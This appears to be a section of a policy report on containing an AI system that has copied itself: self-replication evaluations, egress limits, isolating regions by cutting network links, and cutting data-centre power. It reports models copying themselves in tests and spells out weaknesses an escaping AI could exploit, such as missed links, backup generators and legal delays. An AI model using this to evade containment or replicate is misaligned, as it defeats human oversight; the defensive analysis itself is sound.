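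After a search, Maersk's staff found an intact domain controller in Ghana. It had escaped the malware because a power cut had already taken it offline. The office's connection was so slow that sending the several hundred gigabytes of data to the recovery centre in England would have taken days. Nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria with a hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London. Maersk rebuilt its network from that data.

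Maersk was lucky that one server survived, but with so many servers it wasn't especially improbable. If each of 150 servers is offline half a percent of the time (about two days a year) and the outages are independent, the chance that at least one is offline at any given moment is 53%.

The same odds would work against people trying to delete an AI system. The Ghana server survived because it was disconnected from whatever was destroying the others. It would be just as hard to get a deletion order to an isolated region, so isolation can preserve a copy as well as confine it. Cutting cables also doesn't stop people from carrying data across a border, as happened with the hard drive, and a terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive.

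The comparison is limited because Maersk's staff were looking for the surviving server and wanted to restore it, whereas a forgotten backup of a model stays inactive unless a person or a program starts it. Such copies are hard to find, and this matters most when the regions are reconnected.

### Copies that AI systems make themselves

People made all the copies described so far and usually left some record of them. An AI system that copied itself could create copies that nobody has recorded. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests of the abilities a model would need to copy itself: obtaining money and computing, obtaining the weights, starting a copy on a new machine and keeping it running. AISI tested these abilities separately in closed environments, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. A model that fails these tests probably can't replicate, but passing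 them all doesn't show that it can, because it may be unable to combine the steps.

AISI judged that the first five models it tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the components. Scores have risen quickly. AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that, on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing than at starting a copy and keeping it running. AISI thought a model was unlikely to succeed outside a test, where it would also have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

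Other researchers have tested the whole process. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) defines self-replication as creating a separate, running copy with the same functions on a device that the system can already access. One small open-weight model did this in 70% of attempts. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested a harder task, in which the model first had to gain access to the other machine. Some models refused in many runs. The researchers excluded those refusals from their success rates, but the last column below includes them.

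| Model | Released | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | – | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 33% | 27% |

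The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months. But the researchers had told the models to replicate, so the results are evidence of ability, not of a tendency to replicate unprompted. Each target machine had one easily exploited weakness and no other defences. The Claude and GPT models also copied Qwen's weights, as they had no way to transfer their own. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a commercial model can get its own weights out of its developer's data centres, the step that would turn case 1 into something worse. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and some of the copies made further copies, though the larger Qwen model's success rate fell to 9% at the second step and 6% at the third.

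Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it in their sample had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the models with the highest success rates in the table. They also found that none of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the test. That criticism still applies to the newer results, because a success rate against undefended machines doesn't show how a model would fare against defended ones.

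### What outgoing limits and an inventory would change

To make it less likely that copies survive elsewhere, operators could limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights, and developers could keep an inventory of every copy. Both measures have to be in place before an emergency, since a limit can't bring back a file that has already left.

Limits on outgoing traffic are most promising in case 1, where the system runs only in known data centres. A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A server that writes 5,000 words a second sends out about a quarter of a megabit per second. If the operator capped outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, the service could continue, but a terabyte of weights would take 93 days to leave. The cap has to cover all the machines together, because a thousand servers with 1 megabit per second each could send out the same terabyte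 in 2.2 hours. A large service would need a higher total cap, which would delay the weights less. The developer also needs an approved route for sending weights to new sites, and that route would need separate protection. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. Watching outgoing traffic can also provide a warning. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, unusual outgoing transfers in July 2026 alerted the institute to unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents in a test, which it contained about an hour after discovery.

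An inventory for case 1 would list backups, servers, partners' copies and encryption keys. Because the developer placed the copies, it could use the inventory to replace the guess of 5% per region with a definite answer for nearly every region. Engineers might then be able to delete or disable every copy without cutting any links.

In case 2, where copies run on rented machines, the cloud provider would have to apply the limits. Many of its customers have good reasons to send out terabytes of video or scientific data, and a strict cap would drive them away, so the provider is more likely to investigate unusual transfers than to block all large ones. Its billing records show which servers are rented and by whom, but they are a poor guide to where the copies are because they don't show which model is on each server.

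Proposals for government inventories mostly concern chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded measures by technological readiness. It found no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors or to inspecting data centres. Gathering AI chips into a few registered data centres would take significant effort, and chips that can securely verify their own location do not yet exist even as working prototypes. Investigators in case 2 could use a register of chips to decide where to look for running copies, but it would not help them find backups, which need only a disk.

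Neither measure helps much in case 3, where copies are already scattered over unlisted machines. Limits on the developer's network don't stop people from passing a published file to one another, and no inventory can cover their copies. The spread has to be prevented earlier, by securing the weights or not publishing them. Barnett and colleagues think governments could restrict open releases without any new technology, but they give their lowest grade to monitoring consumer hardware and to designing models that run only on particular chips. They also recommend that governments start tracking AI chips internationally soon, because waiting will make it harder.

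## Can a region's network links be cut?

To isolate a region, people have to know which links cross its boundary and get the organisations that control those links to cut them. Both are easiest for a single building and get progressively harder for a cloud region, a country and the whole internet.

### How traffic finds its way

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, called autonomous systems, each run separately by an organisation such as an internet provider, a university or a cloud company. Every machine that outsiders can reach has a numerical address, and each network holds its addresses in blocks. Under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), a network announces to its neighbours which blocks it can deliver traffic to. The neighbours pass the announcement on, and routers, the machines that direct traffic, keep a constantly updated list of paths to each block.

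Martinho and Strickx give an example with six networks in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*. Traffic between two of them normally passes through one other network, but if that path fails, it can take a longer one through three others. Routers switch paths automatically. This makes the internet reliable, but it also means that any remaining link soon takes over traffic from links that engineers have cut.

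A network can also withdraw its announcement of a route to a set of addresses. Routers elsewhere then delete the route and stop forwarding traffic to those addresses. But the cable still works and the equipment at both ends still has power, so a new announcement restores the connection. A private line between two sites may not depend on public announcements.

DNS is a separate service that turns names into addresses. A program sends a name to a resolver, a server usually run by an internet provider or a company such as Cloudflare. The resolver stores recent answers and reuses them for a while. For other names, it queries the root servers, then the servers for an ending such as .com, then the name owner's servers. Without DNS, most websites and services are hard to find, but the paths to them remain open, so a program that already has the address can still connect.

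*Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, by Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, distinguishes three ways to disconnect a network. Staff can unplug equipment or switch it off, which usually requires somebody at every site. Operators can disrupt routing, for example by withdrawing announcements. They can also leave the routes in place and set their routers to discard the traffic (packet filtering). Operators can do the last two remotely and undo them just as easily, which is convenient in an ordinary emergency. But anyone else who gains control of the routers can undo them too, so unplugging cables is safer if an AI system might have obtained an operator's credentials.

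The links that operators would have to deal with differ at each scale.

| Scale | Links across the boundary | Who controls them | What an order would have them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | Fibre entering the building; separate lines for remote management; mobile and satellite connections | Building operator, tenants, telecoms carriers | Close the outside connections and unplug the fibre; carriers disable the far ends |
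| One cloud region | The provider's private backbone; connections to internet providers and exchanges; customers' leased lines | Mainly the cloud company; also carriers and customers | Close both the backbone and the public connections at every site |
| One country | Submarine and land cables; foreign networks at exchanges; private backbones; satellites; mobile signals across borders | Carriers, cable owners, cloud companies, satellite operators, sometimes a state gateway | Withdraw routes or discard traffic at the border; disable cables where they land; stop satellite service in the territory |
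| The world | All of these, plus the links within countries | Thousands of organisations under many governments | Act almost simultaneously in nearly every country |

### One data centre

Fibre usually enters a large data centre at two or more points, so that a single digging accident can't take it offline. If one company owns the building, the servers and the routers, its staff can close the outside connections from a console and then unplug the fibres where they enter. A carrier can also disable its line from its own premises at the other end, which would help if the data centre's operator were unwilling or unreachable.

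Many data centres also have a separate line through which engineers can reach the equipment when the main network fails. Responders would need to cut this line too, but it may be their only way to observe the machines once the other links are down. A sensible plan would put staff in the building to monitor the machines before cutting it.

Colocation buildings are more complicated because tenants often order their own lines from different carriers, and some run cables directly to other tenants. The building's owner may know which carriers serve the site but not everything that one tenant's servers can reach. In case 2, where copies run on traceable rented machines, responders could trace and cut one tenant's connections or cut off the entire building. Cutting off the building requires less information but does more damage, because it disconnects every tenant.

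Feldgoise and colleagues describe a similar range of network measures, from blocking one address to disconnecting many. They use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a measure, who may not be the developer. Responders need to know who the owner is and how to contact them. For a colocation building, that could mean a list of carriers with a night-time telephone number for each.

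### One cloud region

A cloud region has more links than a single building does, but one company controls most of them. Large cloud companies carry much of the traffic between their regions on private backbones. An order to only internet providers and exchanges would therefore leave a region connected to the company's other regions, and through them to the rest of the internet. The company would have to cut its backbone links too.

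Facebook accidentally showed that a company can cut its data centres' network links. Its *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the failure to the system that manages the capacity of its global backbone. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook: We Disconnected Our Data Centers From the Internet* quotes the company's explanation that somebody issued a command during routine maintenance to check how much backbone capacity was available. The command took down every backbone connection, which cut off all of Facebook's data centres. An auditing program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

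DNS failed next. Facebook answered DNS requests from smaller sites. It had set each site to withdraw its BGP routes if it lost contact with the data centres, because that normally meant the site had a bad connection. This time every site lost contact and withdrew its routes, so nobody could reach the DNS servers, although they were still working. Martinho and Strickx observed from Cloudflare that some of Facebook's other addresses kept their routes, but these were of little use because programs couldn't look up the names. Facebook.com was unavailable from about 15:50 to 21:20 UTC. Apps and people kept retrying, so DNS resolvers elsewhere received 30 times as many queries as usual.

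Facebook's engineers would normally have repaired the fault remotely, but their tools relied on the network that had failed. Technicians had to go to the data centres, where security procedures delayed their access to the servers. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* adds that employees were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's security login.

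The outage is good evidence that one command can cut off all the data centres on a private backbone, but weaker evidence about isolating one region. To separate Virginia from its other regions, a company would need an accurate list of the links that lead there, which it wouldn't need to take down every link. Facebook's data centres also mainly served Facebook, while a cloud region has thousands of customers, some with their own leased lines. The DNS sites withdrew their routes because of a safety rule that nobody had designed for this situation, so a company planning to isolate a region would have to check how its automatic systems would respond.

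### One country: Egypt in 2011

The best evidence about cutting off large areas comes from governments that have disconnected their own populations, usually during protests. On 27 January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to close their international connections. Cowie's *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011) reported that about 3,500 BGP routes disappeared almost at once, which cut off the four largest providers and all their customers. Dainotti and colleagues counted blocks of addresses and found that 176 out of 2,928 were still visible later that night. Most returned on 2 February. RIPE NCC's *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January* records both the withdrawal and the return.

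The cables stayed in service. Cowie noted that the important fibre routes between Europe and Asia, which cross Egypt, appeared unaffected. Egypt's own networks had disappeared from the world's routing tables, but other countries' traffic still passed through Egypt.

The shutdown also had exceptions. A provider called Noor Group kept all 83 of its routes and stayed connected through Telecom Italia. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange, and Cowie wondered whether the government had spared Noor so that the markets could open. Dainotti and colleagues found that these routes also served two national banks and that all 83 disappeared together on 31 January. During the shutdown, 1% of test messages to Egyptian addresses received an answer, compared with 16–17% on a normal day. Labovitz (2011), in *Re: Connectivity status for Egypt*, measured Egyptian traffic across many providers and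 saw it fall to "a handful of megabits".

Egypt could cut its international connections because very few organisations controlled them. Dainotti and colleagues explain that all the submarine fibre led to one building, the Ramses Exchange, which belonged to the state telecoms company. They attribute the shutdown's success to this concentration rather than to any new technique. The United States, where most of the world's large AI clusters are, routes its international traffic through many landing sites, carriers and private backbones, so an American shutdown order would have to reach many more organisations.

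### One country: Iran from 2019 to 2026

Iran's network is even more centralised than Egypt's was, and its government has repeatedly used that centralisation to close foreign links. Nearly all foreign traffic passes through the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), while a research institute runs a smaller gateway, mainly for universities. Iran has also built a domestic network that can keep government and other important services running when the foreign links are closed.

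*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) compares the shutdowns of 2019, 2022 and 2026. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) collects public measurements of the January shutdown and reviews earlier ones. The table combines their findings.

| Shutdown | Main method | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019, about 6 days | Withdrawing some routes and discarding traffic | Routes to 55% of Iran's address blocks at the lowest point, down from 85% |
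| September 2022, about 2 weeks | Nightly curfews on mobile networks, about 100 hours in all | Fixed-line connections |
| June 2025, about 2 weeks | Filtering at the national gateway | About 10% of international traffic |
| January 2026, from 8 January | Discarding traffic at the gateway | About 98% of the address space still had routes, but only 3% answered test messages |
| 1 March to 26 May 2026 | Discarding traffic at the gateway | About 1% of the machines normally visible from abroad |

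Iran changed its main shutdown method between 2019 and 2026. In 2019 TIC withdrew many routes, as Egypt had done, so anyone watching BGP could detect the shutdown. In 2026 it left most routes in place and discarded the traffic. According to Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 80–88% of Iran's address blocks remained in the global routing tables throughout, and BGP data hardly changed when the shutdown began or ended. An authority that isolated a region could not use BGP alone to check the cut, because a route may lead to a router that discards everything, and a missing route doesn't prove that a private line is closed.

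The gateway cut off a very large part of the country. Regular scans from abroad found about 935,000 Iranian machines before the January shutdown, and 10,000 to 11,000 in late March and early April. Probes from five cities abroad received no reply from about 97% of the address blocks, although firewalls or unused addresses can also explain the lack of reply.

The remaining machines stayed reachable for different reasons. Many were behind the gateway and belonged to a mobile operator, hosting companies, the state backbone and TIC itself. These presumably stayed reachable because the state needed some of them. Others had never been behind the gateway. ArvanCloud, an Iranian company that delivers web content, received about 98% of its observed connections through foreign sites. SabaIdea, which runs video services, had 15 address blocks, and five had a route through a foreign content-delivery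 company. TIC could not block those five without disrupting that company's other customers, so they stayed reachable.

A list of the networks registered in a country doesn't reliably show which links cross its border. An Iranian company may have some of its servers in Germany, and cutting Iran's links wouldn't isolate those. Shared services make the boundary even less clear, because the same address can lead to machines in several countries.

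The measurements could also have misled anyone checking whether the cut was holding. Between early April and mid-May, the number of machines that seemed visible rose sevenfold. Someone relying on that count would have concluded in April that the isolation was failing, although the share of blocks that answered ordinary probes had stayed at about 2%. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced the increase to gateway equipment that was generating empty replies to one type of scan. Some replies came from addresses that no individual machine can have. After the shutdown ended, about 3 million phantom machines raised the total to 3.6 times its normal level.

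All of these measurements were made from outside Iran and count machines that respond to probes, so they can't rule out a machine that ignores every probe but sends messages abroad. They also show little about traffic within the country. Aceto and colleagues report that in January the authorities at first also cut the domestic network and landlines. If they had cut only the foreign links, AI copies inside Iran could have kept communicating with one another.

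### The world

In the RAND study, Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the whole internet: stopping BGP, stopping DNS, and physically disconnecting exchanges and cables. A government could combine these methods.

For BGP, Vermeer focuses on the Tier 1 providers, the large backbone companies that can reach the entire internet through free agreements with one another. If all of them withdrew their routes together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Nobody publishes a definitive list of these companies, and many are outside the United States. Monitoring systems at other networks would also detect the change and might automatically filter or reverse it. A variant would work through the certificates that some networks use to verify routes, but too few networks use them for it to have much effect.

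The BGP approach would work only if the US government could take control of nearly all the Tier 1 providers at once, those providers could then stop routing quickly, and the AI could not arrange fast connections through smaller or private networks. Vermeer considers the last condition especially doubtful for a highly capable system. Vermeer also mentions in passing that compelling only the American Tier 1 providers might isolate the United States from other countries. This regional cut would need far fewer foreign companies to cooperate.

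Vermeer thinks disabling DNS might be more tractable. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 mirrored instances around the world, and many other servers store copies of their data. If the root servers were shut down, lookups would continue until the stored answers expired, and most would probably fail after a day. This would work only if the United States could take control of all 12 operators at once, the stored copies were not an adequate substitute, and the AI needed names to find other machines. Vermeer doubts the last condition most, because names exist mainly for human convenience and a capable system could use numerical addresses.

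Physical disconnection would be more robust because it doesn't depend on which protocols the AI uses. But there are more than 1,000 active internet exchanges (the Internet Society counts over 1,500) and, as of early 2025, more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer concludes that nobody could disconnect all of them in time. The work would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement. Satellites, connections within countries and private links between large companies would remain even if every exchange and submarine cable were shut down.

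A smaller operation could still cause widespread disruption. Submarine cables carry more than 99% of intercontinental traffic, and a few exchanges, in cities such as São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London, handle a disproportionate share of other backbone traffic. Vermeer estimates that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. This is a judgement based on how concentrated the traffic is, not on a simulation or test. One of the figures behind it, that 50–70% of all traffic passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, dates from 2016. Disrupted traffic may also be rerouted, so the estimate is a better guide to lost capacity than to how many places would be completely cut off.

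Vermeer concludes that none of the study's options, including an internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses and AI countermeasures, is likely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. A shutdown would at best contain the system, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet. Vermeer therefore puts the most emphasis on prevention and on planning with other countries beforehand, which could allow quick local, regional and national responses.

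Many of the difficulties with regional isolation come from Vermeer's assumption that the United States acts alone and without warning. Advance agreements could bring in foreign carriers and exchanges. But a capable AI may not need BGP or DNS at all, so a plan for case 3, where copies are on unlisted machines, would still have to deal with the physical links.

### The chance of cutting every link

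A region's cut set is the full list of links that engineers must sever to separate it from everything else. It doesn't include links that run entirely inside the region. If engineers have a probability p of severing each of the n links in the cut set, independently of the others, the probability that they sever all of them is p^n.

Even a very reliable procedure for cutting links will often miss at least one when a region has many. If engineers have an independent 99% chance of cutting each link, their chance of cutting every link is about 61% in a region with 50 links (0.99^50) and about 37% in a region with 100 (0.99^100).

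| Links in the cut set | Chance of severing all, at 99% each | Chance of severing all, at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

To have a 95% chance of cutting all 100 links, engineers would need a 99.95% success rate on each one. It may be easier to check the links and try again. If engineers can identify every link that survived the first attempt, and a second attempt also works 99% of the time, the chance of cutting all 100 rises from 37% to 99%. The Iranian measurements suggest that surviving links are difficult to detect from outside, but the companies at each end of a link can check it much more easily.

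Real links don't fail independently. If one carrier controls 40 of the 100 links and ignores the order, all 40 stay open. If a single gateway controls every link, one decision may close them all. Egypt and Iran had many cables and thousands of routes but few decision-makers, so the number of organisations that have to act may be a better measure of how hard a region is to cut off than the number of cables.

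The calculation also assumes that the list is complete. Engineers won't deliberately cut a link they don't know about, so if there is a 10% chance that the list omits one, the overall chance of success can hardly exceed 90%, even if they cut every link on the list. A cloud company could reduce this risk by comparing its records with the equipment at each site. In a country with many private networks, there may be no single organisation able to do that.

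The accidental incidents that Gruetzemacher describes may end even if some links stay open. A missed link matters more when a system is trying to get out, because the system may simply reroute its messages through that link.

### What a partial cut does

The effect of a partial cut depends on the capacity of the remaining links. Suppose a region has 100 fibre links, each carrying 100 gigabits per second. Cutting 99 of them would halt the largest kinds of synchronised training between regions, but the last link could still carry a terabyte of weights out of the region in 80 seconds if nothing else were using it.

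If only a slow link survives, large transfers take a long time, but many text messages can still get through. Suppose 5 megabits per second remain, roughly the "handful" that Labovitz saw in Egypt. A terabyte would take more than 18 days to transfer, but the link could carry about 200 messages of 500 words every second, or 18 million a day.

Other people would also be trying to use the link. If the AI system got only a thousandth of its capacity, sending the terabyte would take about 50 years, while sending one message would take about five seconds. Congestion would cause further delays and lose some messages, but a program can easily resend a short message. So a partial cut can keep a large model from leaving the region without stopping copies on the two sides from coordinating.

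Bitcoin use in Iran may be a real example of this difference, since a typical Bitcoin transaction is only a few hundred bytes. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that internet traffic stayed below 1% of earlier levels for most of the spring shutdown. A measure of Iranian Bitcoin activity fell to about 20% of its usual level near the start but passed 75% by the end. The comparison is only suggestive, because we can't tell from the transaction data whether ordinary households could reach their wallets, and people abroad may have made some of the transactions.

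Authorities may also leave links open on purpose, as Egypt apparently did for its stock exchange. Hospitals, emergency services and the engineers managing the isolation would have a strong claim to an exemption. Besides limiting the capacity of these connections, operators would have to restrict which machines can use each one and what they can send, and keep checking that the restrictions work.

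## Would cutting the electricity work better?

Cutting all power to a data centre would stop any copy of an AI system running there, whereas isolation would leave it running. But engineers build data centres to keep working when the grid fails, so disconnecting one from the grid usually just switches its machines to another supply.

### From the transmission line to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data centre over high-voltage transmission lines. At a substation, transformers lower the voltage, and circuit breakers (heavy switches) can disconnect the site. The current then passes through the site's own switchgear, which selects either the grid or the generators as the source. Next, it passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which usually contains batteries. Power distribution units divide it among the racks of servers, and each server converts it to the low voltage that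 chips need.

NERC, which writes reliability rules for the North American grid, describes in its *Incident Review* how backup power takes over. When the grid voltage drops, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) immediately switches to its batteries. These last long enough to start a diesel generator, which then supplies the UPS. Some sites have central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts, while others put units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. A third design uses a spinning flywheel to power the equipment while a diesel engine starts.

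The table describes a typical site with diesel generators.

| Where someone cuts the supply | Who can do it | How long the computers keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line or substation | The utility, often on the grid operator's instruction | Hours or days, on generators |
| The site's main switchgear | Data centre staff | The same, unless staff also stop the generators |
| Generators, with the grid already off | Data centre staff | Usually minutes, on batteries |
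| Output of a central UPS | Data centre staff | They stop at once, unless the racks have a second supply or their own batteries |
| Power distribution unit or rack breaker | Data centre staff | They stop at once if staff open every feed and the rack has no batteries |
| Individual server | Its owner or tenant, remotely or by hand | It stops at once, but a remote command may restart it |

The utility controls only the first of these points, and every quick way to stop the computers is inside the building. Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, intended for fires and electrical accidents, that disconnects the equipment from both the grid and the UPS. So a cooperative operator can shut a site down quickly without the utility's help. An authority would turn to the utility mainly when the operator refused or couldn't be reached, and then nobody inside would stop the generators.

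### What happened in northern Virginia

The best evidence about backup power comes from accidents in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a transmission line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

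Many data centres had controls that counted such dips and moved the site to backup power after three within a minute. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and didn't return for hours, because staff had to reconnect these sites by hand. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres. NERC found that the customers' own equipment, not the utility's, had disconnected all of this load. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres at 60.

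The grid operator saw demand fall, as it would have if the data centres had shut down. An authority therefore can't check that a site's computers have stopped by measuring how much grid power the site draws. It would need someone in the building or a meter on the supply to the racks.

Colgan and colleagues base their warning about backup power partly on two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They don't name the events in their summary, but Northern Virginia has had at least four that might qualify, including the one in July 2024. The two events therefore probably overlap with the evidence here and shouldn't count as additional cases.

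| Event | What happened | Time on backup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 megawatts moved to backup after a line fault | Hours for most of the load |
| 17 February 2025 | About 1,500 megawatts left the grid suddenly | – |
| Summer 2025 | A fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County | Several days |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 megawatts moved to backup after a line fault | Up to 30 minutes |

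The February 2025 figure comes from PJM, which operates the grid in northern Virginia and much of the eastern United States. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes the latest event, the largest of its kind PJM has experienced. Part of a transmission line overheated and came loose, apparently because somebody had tightened its bolts incorrectly.

The line faults are good evidence that backup supplies can take over from the grid on a very large scale. They are weaker evidence of how long those supplies can last, because the grid recovered quickly and most sites could have returned to it. The substation fire is better evidence of that, because data centres spent several days on backup, according to Virginia's environmental agency, cited in Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. But nobody was trying to keep the power off in any of these events, and fuel suppliers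 were free to deliver.

Backup equipment also fails sometimes. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that rapid swings in the power demand of AI chips are making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out. Some sites might therefore shut down soon after losing grid power, but an authority couldn't know in advance which ones.

### How long the fuel lasts

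Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts, including cooling, and runs on diesel for 48 hours. It uses 4,800 megawatt-hours, or 4.8 million kilowatt-hours. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40% of it into electricity, so each kilowatt-hour takes about a quarter of a litre:

4,800,000 kilowatt-hours × 0.25 litres per kilowatt-hour = 1.2 million litres

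Manufacturers' figures are similar. A two-megawatt generator, a common size, burns a little over 500 litres an hour at full load, and the site would need 50 of them running at once.

A road tanker carries about 34,000 litres, so the site would use about 35 tankers of fuel in 48 hours, or one every 80 minutes. If it started with 48 hours of fuel in its tanks, it could run that long without deliveries. After that, police could stop the site fairly easily by turning tankers away.

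The fuel could last longer than 48 hours, though, if the site used less power. At 10 megawatts, it would last about 20 days. An authority that planned to wait for the tanks to run dry would need to know how much fuel the site had and how much of the site was still running.

### Sites that make their own electricity

Some new data centres get most of their electricity from their own power plants, partly because a grid connection can take years. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the analysis firm Occam Edge is tracking 12 such projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes dozens of temporary gas turbines that power the expansion of the Colossus complex.

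A grid operator can't switch off a site that has no grid connection, and disconnecting a site that relies mainly on its own power plant may have little effect. The nearest equivalent is to close the valve on the gas pipeline, which involves a different company and different regulators. The turbines would keep running until the gas left in the pipe ran too low.

Cutting a data centre's main power supply might not stop its computers. In July 2026 the gas turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia were down for 24 hours, and Axios reports that the site ran on diesel generators. To stop a site like that, responders would have to cut off the gas and diesel and disconnect the batteries.

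### What Texas requires

Texas already requires utilities to prepare to disconnect some large data centres. *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 Texas law, covers the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which supplies most of the state. It has three main provisions on reducing demand.

| Provision | Which sites | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnection in a severe shortage | Customers on high-voltage lines that connected after 31 December 2025, apart from some critical industrial and gas facilities | Accept cuts during firm load shed, when the operator disconnects customers because supplies are short |
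| Use of backup generators | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts whose backup can meet at least half their demand | Run the generators or reduce demand when ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy |
| Paid reductions | Sites of at least 75 megawatts that volunteer | Reduce demand after at least 24 hours' notice, until the emergency ends |

Before connecting a customer, the utility must have a procedure and any necessary equipment in place for disconnecting that customer in a severe shortage. This would also help in an AI emergency, because somebody will already have decided which breaker to open and whom to call. Sites that connected before this requirement took effect are exempt.

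The law is meant to relieve the grid, which a data centre can do equally well by shutting down its servers or running them on diesel. The provision on backup generators explicitly allows either. According to Utility Dive, the voluntary programme also lets sites switch to backup. Firm load shed cuts the grid supply, but the law doesn't require the site to keep its generators off. A data centre could therefore comply with all three provisions without stopping any computation. The provisions are also triggered by electricity shortages, so the law would be little help when power was plentiful.

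Authorities and utilities elsewhere in the United States have treated data centres similarly. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that the department wanted to free electricity for air conditioning. In Mississippi, the utility Entergy warned Amazon that it would have to take the company's data centres off the grid at peak times. The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning* describes Amazon's response.

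Texas has been implementing its law during 2026. In July the state's Public Utility Commission approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that it could cut its demand quickly in a grid emergency. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) suggests that the order could become a template for similar sites. In August the governor paused new data centre connections while the state audited 474 gigawatts of requests. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission adopted its standards for connecting large customers in September, after dropping a non-refundable fee and relaxing some deadlines.

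The commission also wants data centres to stop leaving the grid unexpectedly. Webb (2026), in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, reports a unanimous vote in July for "ride-through" rules, which aim to prevent cascading outages by requiring large sites to stay connected during brief disturbances. The rules wouldn't prevent a utility from disconnecting a site deliberately, but they do mean that the main regulatory effort at present is to keep data centres connected.

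According to Colgan and colleagues, no US official could quickly and lawfully order a power cut-off. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) adds that an agent might copy itself elsewhere while authorities waited for a court order. Even if the order came immediately, the agent might still escape, because a site with working generators and network links would stay online for hours and a copy can be sent in minutes.

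### Cutting power inside the building

Staff in the building can avoid the problem of backup power by disconnecting racks or servers directly. Shutting servers down remotely is usually fastest. Most servers contain a small management computer that can switch the rest of the machine on or off, so an engineer with the right credentials can shut down thousands of servers with one command. But anyone else with those credentials can switch them on again, so staff should then open the breakers for each rack and lock them open. Racks often have two separate power feeds, and staff have to open the breakers on both.

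Researchers have also proposed controls on the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips that chip can communicate with, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

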